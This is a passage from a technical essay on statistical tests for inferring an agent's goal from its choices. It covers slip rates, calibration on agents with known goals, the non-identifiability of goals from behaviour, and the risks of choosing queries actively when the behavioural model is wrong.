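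The lower limit isn't a safe substitute, because it assumes that the agent pursues G0. An agent with goal G1 that follows P1 exactly has the same policy as a mixture of 89 percent P0 and 11 percent slips, with nine in ten of the slips going to c. An observer who sets ε to fit the observed choices would attribute the whole difference between the goals to slips, and the test could never reject G0.

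Chen and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use ε. In the example, it works like the total variation test of relative fit and favors G1 if the agent takes a in less than 84.95 percent of its choices. If D, the total variation distance between P0 and P1, is more than 2ε, they prove that the two worst-case error probabilities after n choices add up to at most

4·exp(−n·(D − 2ε)²/2).

The observer can run this test without knowing ε, but the bound on its error rate depends on ε. With D = 0.099, the bound falls to one percent after about 1,220 choices if the agent never slips, 7,900 if ε is 3 percent, and 33,000 if it is 4 percent. An observer who stops after 1,220 choices and reports a one percent error rate has assumed that ε is zero. The bound also holds only if the observer fixes the number of choices in advance.

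### Calibration on agents with known goals

The other possible source of a bound is agents whose goals the observer knows. The observer trains agents toward G0, records their choices in the situations of the planned test, and computes for each agent the quantity the test requires, such as the mean of the clipped factor.

If the agent under test and m calibration agents are a random sample from one population, each of the m + 1 agents is equally likely to depart most from the model. The agent under test therefore departs more than all the others with probability at most 1/(m + 1). With 99 calibration agents, that is 1 percent. If α is also 1 percent, the total chance of a false rejection is at most 2 percent. This reasoning requires each calibration agent's departure to be known, which in practice takes a large sample from each agent. For example, if an agent never takes c in 147 choices in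 one situation, that is enough to show with 99 percent confidence that it takes c there less than 3.1 percent of the time.

Buchanan and Foster offer a small example of such agents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 and 0.004560 from its choices on new menus. The fitted utilities explained 99.9 and 99.4 percent of the variance. They write that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but the estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors away from the targets. These differences are small, at 13 and 1.3 percent of the targets, but systematic.

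The fit is also close because the fine-tuning moved the model's scores directly toward the odds that the Boltzmann formula gives for the target utility. An agent that learned the same goal by earning rewards would not be trained to choose with those exact probabilities. With only two calibration agents, the bound on the chance that a third departs further than both is one third.

Brown and Young had enough agents for a bound below one percent, but an agent trained toward a known goal may learn a different one. In new mazes, shape influenced their agents' choices more than color did, and agents trained in two stages kept pursuing features of the first goal. An observer who counted such choices as slips would get too large a radius. To exclude the agents that made them, the observer would already have to know which agents have goal G0.

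Above all, the agent under test has to resemble the calibration agents. Jang and colleagues measured how far OLMo 2 models were, on average, from requested distributions at successive stages of training. The distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three further stages. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on stated distributions can reduce the distance. Neither study measured distance from a goal's nominal policy, but the results show that a bound measured at one stage of training may be wrong at the next. If the agent's origin is unknown, the observer doesn't know which population to sample calibration agents from.

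*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives sets of possible actions instead of single predictions, because an agent's observed behavior may fit several internal models of the world. These models can lead to different actions once conditions change.

### A wrong policy or a wrong goal

An observer without a bound can at least check whether P0 fits the agent's behavior. In the example, the observer could watch 100 choices and declare P0 wrong if the agent takes c at least twice. An agent that follows P0 fails this check in 0.5 percent of cases, and the agent that slips 3 percent of the time fails it in 82 percent.

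A failed check counts against P0 but not against G0, because agents that pursue G0 with slips fail it too. Passing it isn't strong evidence for P0, since after 100 choices without c, the probability of c could still be as high as 4.5 percent at 99 percent confidence. The check is mainly useful as a warning when both P0 and P1 fail it.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, run such a check on language models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a single utility function produced the answers, the difference between the amounts for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the answers. This is good evidence against the usual behavioral model, but it doesn't show what the person wants.

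Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot determine which goal an agent pursues, even if the observer knows the agent's policy in every situation. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output the policy in question. If the hypothesis that the agent pursues G0 allows every planner, no behavior can count against it.

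The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any compatible pair must contain the information in the policy, since applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. That sets an approximate minimum length, and several absurd pairs come close to it:

- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
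- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

They also show that simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner p pursuing a reward R produces the agent's policy, then a planner that first reverses the sign of its reward produces the same policy from −R, and the program is only slightly longer. The results require a programming language in which operations such as negation are short, because a language could always be designed to favor a particular answer. They conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out how much detail the reasonable explanation would need, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more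 than what they will pay for wine.

Yet people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do so, people must share assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behavior, and that these assumptions were not learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and proposes learning the link between behavior and reward from tasks with known rewards. This replaces an assumption about rationality with the assumption that the link stays the same in new tasks, which raises the transfer problem again.

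A test between two given goals avoids the theorem only because it excludes most planners. The 5 percent limit on c, for example, excludes every planner that makes an agent with goal G0 take c more often. Under that limit, an agent that takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 doesn't pursue G0. Without the limit, the agent may pursue G1 competently or G0 with slips in 11 percent of its choices, and an observer can't tell which by watching more choices in the same situation. Choices in a different situation could help if the observer assumes that slips occur at the same rate everywhere. If the rate may vary freely, whatever the agent does there is again consistent with either goal, given a suitable planner.

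## Second dispute: whether choosing queries actively makes wrong rejections likelier

In many tests the observer decides which situation the agent faces next. A researcher who tests a language model writes every prompt, and someone who studies a robot can rearrange the room before each choice. A situation the observer chooses is called a query, and well-chosen queries can shorten a test considerably. But the observer uses the behavioral model to choose them, so if the model is wrong, the observer may pick the queries on which its errors do the most harm.

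### Chernoff's rule

Herman Chernoff published the standard rule for picking queries in 1959. As Chernoff (1973) explains in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, the observer finds the best-fitting hypothesis after every response and picks the query with the largest KL divergence of that hypothesis from its rival. With two goals, this means the largest KL(P1, P0) when G1 is ahead and the largest KL(P0, P1) when G0 is ahead. KL(P1, P0) is the rate at which ln L(n) rises under P1, and KL(P0, P1) is the rate at which it falls under P0.

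With several rival goals, a query may separate the favored goal well from some rivals and badly from others. The observer therefore chooses queries at random, in the proportions that make evidence grow fastest against the rival that is hardest to rule out. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes this growth rate as the value of a zero-sum game.

The rule is asymptotically optimal. As the cost of an observation goes to zero, another procedure can do better under one hypothesis only by doing an order of magnitude worse under another. Chernoff acknowledges that the rule gives an estimate from a few early observations as much weight as one from many, which is a weakness. *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) compared it with a criterion by Box and Hill, which selects the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty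 the most. According to Chernoff, the Box–Hill criterion did better in both of their simulated problems at error rates near 5 percent, apparently because his own rule could begin with uninformative experiments.

### Why the guarantee survives when the model is right

The earlier responses determine which query q the rule selects next. If the agent follows P0 on that query, the expected value of the next factor is again one. This is true for every q, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false rejection to α, however the earlier responses affected the choice of query. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) obtains its guarantee from the same inequality when the experimenter chooses among several sources of data.

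The guarantee requires the observer to choose each query before seeing the response. It fails if the observer asks two queries each time and records only the response with the larger likelihood ratio. With the two queries in the next example, the expected factor is then 1.23 even for an agent that follows P0 exactly.

### Two queries with opposite rankings

The observer can now choose between the three-action query used so far and a second query with two actions, d and e. On the second query, the nominal policy gives d and e probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 under G0, and 0.5 each under G1.

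| | Three-action query | Two-action query |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence if G1 is favored | 0.367 | 0.087 |
| KL divergence if G0 is favored | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Slip rate at which the drift changes sign | 2.1% | 13.9% |
| Drift if a G0 agent slips 3% of the time | +0.041 | −0.064 |
| Worst-case growth rate, contamination radius 3% | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The slips go to c on the first query and to e on the second, the actions that count most against G0.

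Chernoff's rule always selects the three-action query, whichever goal is ahead. If the model is right, this query detects an agent that follows P1 after about 12.5 choices, compared with 53 for the two-action query. It is faster because P0 makes c nearly impossible, but for the same reason a few slips onto c are enough to reverse the drift.

For the agent that pursues G0 and slips in 3 percent of its choices, the rule therefore falsely rejects G0 with probability one. An observer who asked only the two-action query would falsely reject G0 in 1.9 to 2.8 percent of runs, which is not far above the promised one percent. Tossing a coin to pick each query gives an average drift of −0.012 and a false rejection rate between 61 and 78 percent.

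*Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) notes that Chernoff's algorithm assumes a known response distribution for every query under every hypothesis, and that later versions add a small amount of uniform exploration. A small amount would not be enough here, because the drift becomes negative only if two-action queries make up at least 39 percent of all queries.

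The rule can also let a few unlucky choices near the start lead to a wrong verdict. If the policy under G0 on the second query is changed to (0.75, 0.25), the KL divergence there is 0.131 when G0 is favored and 0.144 when G1 is, so the rule uses the two-action query while G0 is ahead and the three-action query once G1 is ahead. For the agent with 3 percent slips, the drift is −0.106 while G0 is ahead and +0.041 while G1 is ahead, so whichever goal is ahead tends to pull further ahead.

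### Experiments with wrong models

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a related problem, in which the observer estimates a parameter instead of testing a goal. Queries there are usually chosen by expected information gain, the amount by which a response is expected to reduce uncertainty about the parameter. With equal prior probabilities for G0 and G1, the three-action query also has the higher expected information gain, 0.034 compared with 0.021.

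*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) covers the case closest to goal testing. Simulated agents accepted or refused gambles, which the observer chose one at a time from a set of 200. The observer assumed expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each payoff's utility by its probability. When this assumption was correct, choosing gambles adaptively identified the best-fitting model faster than choosing them at random.

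In the other condition, the agents followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better, with parameters that no version of expected utility theory could imitate. Across 100 choices and 1,000 simulations, choosing queries adaptively led to systematically worse predictions for the full set of gambles than choosing them at random. This active learning bias tended to be larger when the model was further from the truth, though the relationship was weaker than in the experiments with linear regression.

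Sloman and colleagues also found that assuming noisier responses reduces the bias. In the regression experiments, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed the bias. When they repeated the experiment with the higher assumed noise but the original queries, the improvement was nearly the same, so it came from drawing weaker conclusions rather than from choosing better queries.

The three-action example behaves the same way. If the observer halves the assumed β in both nominal policies on both queries, Chernoff's rule still prefers the three-action query. But for the agent with 3 percent slips, the drift on that query falls from +0.041 to −0.143, because a choice of c now multiplies the evidence by 8.5 instead of 100. The mean factor is 1.04, still slightly above one, so the stated error rate isn't fully restored.

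In other experiments, the choice of queries matters more. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, stress that the observer relies on the model twice, once to pick the query and once to interpret the response. In one of their problems, the observer had to locate two objects by measuring signals at chosen points. When outliers corrupted some of the data, the standard method explored poorly and failed to find both objects. Barlas and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a loss function that gives suspicious data less weight, and used it both to pick queries and to interpret responses. This located both objects and did better than using the loss function for interpretation alone.

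In a study of drug concentrations with only five measurements, their method learned more slowly than the standard method when the model was right and the data were clean, but it often did best when half of the measurements could be outliers. They also tested it on learning an agent's preferences from ten choices between pairs of baskets. In that test they raised the likelihood to the power 0.6, which limits how much any response can change the posterior, and the prediction error was low whether or not the model was right.

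One might conclude that an observer should make the queries resemble the situations the agent will meet later. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that this is only partly true. They split the squared prediction error into three parts:

- the squared error of the best available model;
- the squared distance between the fitted model and that best model;
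- twice the product of the two errors before squaring, which is negative when they tend to cancel.

The observer's queries can't change the first part, but they affect the other two. Unrepresentative queries can magnify the harm from a wrong model, while queries that make the errors cancel reduce it. Tang and colleagues designed a criterion that also favors such canceling, and it gave the best predictions in all three of their experiments. In two of them, locating a sound source and modeling drug concentrations, its queries were the least representative of any method compared. Active choice can therefore beat random choice even with a wrong model, if the criterion accounts for the error.

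None of these studies measured how often a sequential test rejects a true hypothesis. They show that when the model is wrong, choosing queries actively can be worse than choosing them at random. The size of the effect on a goal test depends on which queries are available.

### Choosing queries for robustness

The simplest repair is to apply Chernoff's rule to the least-favorable pair, the two policies within the chosen radius that are hardest to tell apart. With a contamination radius of 3 percent, the rule then picks the two-action query whichever goal is favored. That query scores 0.058 against 0.047 for the three-action query if G1 is favored, and 0.055 against 0.033 if G0 is. The clipped test on the two-action query rejects G0 after about 80 choices in the worst case and 68 if the agent follows P1 exactly. On the three-action query, it needs 97 choices in the worst case and 90 if the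 agent follows P1 exactly.

With the clipped factors, the chance of a false rejection is at most one percent for either query, so the choice between them affects only speed. But if the test uses the original factors, that choice determines whether it rejects the true goal. Choosing queries actively is most dangerous when the test lacks protection against slips.

The best query also depends on the radius. Below about 2.4 percent, the three-action query has the higher worst-case growth rate, and above that the two-action query does. The two-action query remains usable at much larger radii, because its contamination neighborhoods meet only at 16.7 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the three-action query.

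Speed and robustness don't always conflict. Suppose one action has probability 0.9 under G0 and the other has probability 0.9 under G1. The KL divergence of this query is 1.76, and the drift changes sign only when the slip rate reaches 44 percent. Chernoff's rule would choose this query over both of the others. Speed and robustness conflict when the goals mostly agree on every available query and the fastest of these queries relies on a rare action.

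A robust criterion must also use the right kind of neighborhood. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues warn in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) that the standard criterion can favor queries that are highly informative only under the assumed model. They treat the choice of queries as a game against an adversary who may change the joint distribution of parameters and responses within a KL neighborhood. The neighborhood limits the divergence averaged over the queries, so the adversary can use most of the allowance on the most informative ones. The solution is a robust expected information gain with a parameter t between 0 and 1. It equals the ordinary gain at t = 1, and smaller values allow larger departures from the assumed model. The matching update raises the likelihood to the power t.

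In the example, this criterion still ranks the three-action query above the two-action query. At t = 0.5, the robust gain is 0.021 for the three-action query and 0.011 for the two-action query. As t approaches zero, both gains vanish, but the first remains about twice as large as the second. The ranking stays the same because KL divergence gives slips onto a rare action a very large weight. Slips in 3 percent of choices use up 0.077 of the adversary's allowance on the three-action query and only 0.001 on the two-action query. Huber's neighborhoods are therefore the better choice for an observer who expects inattentive slips at a similar rate on every query.

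An active observer can also test the behavioral model itself. Suppose both goals call for the same action with probability 0.999 on some control query. Chernoff's rule would never select this query, because the response gives no evidence about the goal, but the response does reveal slips. If the slip rate is above 3 percent, the agent has less than a one percent chance of completing 152 control queries without a slip. The observer can therefore require that the agent make no slips on these queries before rejecting G0 with the clipped test. If the slip rate is the same on control and test queries, the chance of a false rejection is at most one percent, whatever that rate is. The drawbacks are that the controls take longer than the test and that an agent that follows P0 exactly still has a 14 percent chance of failing them.

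### The condition on every query that may be chosen

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, state the general requirements for a test in which the observer chooses what data to collect. The observer must use only earlier responses to set the query (or the probabilities for drawing it) and the bet, which in a goal test is the rule that turns the response into a factor. Each factor must be nonnegative, and its expected value given the past must be at most one under the null hypothesis.

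For the clipped test, the last requirement means that the radius must hold on every query the observer might choose, after any sequence of earlier responses, not just on average over queries. The agent from the last section, for example, follows P0 in 98 of 100 situations and always takes c in the other two. The clipped test for a 3 percent radius protects this agent as long as the observer draws every situation at random.

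Now suppose the observer follows up suspicious responses by repeating the situation after every c, and draws a new situation at random after an a or b. Once the observer reaches one of the two bad situations, the agent keeps taking c, so the test rejects the true goal with probability one, after about 57 choices on average. If the model were right, this way of choosing situations would be harmless.

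A ban on repeats prevents this. If the observer uses each situation at most once, the two bad situations multiply the evidence by at most 9.8 in total, and the chance of a false rejection is about 1 in 100,000 or less, whatever the order of the queries. The ban also limits the test's length. If the agent follows P1, the clipped test needs about 90 choices, so 100 situations will often be too few.

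The observer can keep repeating queries if it tests a limit on the average instead. The null hypothesis is then that, throughout the test, the agent takes c at most 5 percent of the time on average over the 100 situations. At each step, the observer draws a situation whose probability w of being drawn is known. A choice of c scores 1/(100·w), and any other choice scores zero. The expected score equals the average share of c for any draw probabilities above zero. The betting test from the policy-free approach can use this score directly.

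For example, the observer can give half of the draws to one suspicious situation and spread the other half evenly over all 100. A c in the suspicious situation then scores 0.02, which is below the limit and counts slightly in favor of G0. A c in any other situation scores 2. The agent with two bad situations has an average of about 2.1 percent, so it is protected even though the observer keeps returning to one of them.

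Hsu and Shekhar use this kind of weighting to evaluate language models, and their guarantee holds for any rule that fixes the probabilities in advance and gives every question some chance of being drawn. They add that very small probabilities limit the bets, because a rarely drawn question carries a large weight. Zhou and colleagues, who used a language model as a judge to predict human labels and to choose which prompts to label, found that this limit can make a better model counterproductive. A common design that minimizes the variance of the estimate rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. A wrong prediction on one of those prompts would have a very large weight, so every bet must stay small.

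In simulations, the common design needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent. The proposed design labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the prompt's outcome could fall below the prediction, and it needed fewer labels than every other method tested.
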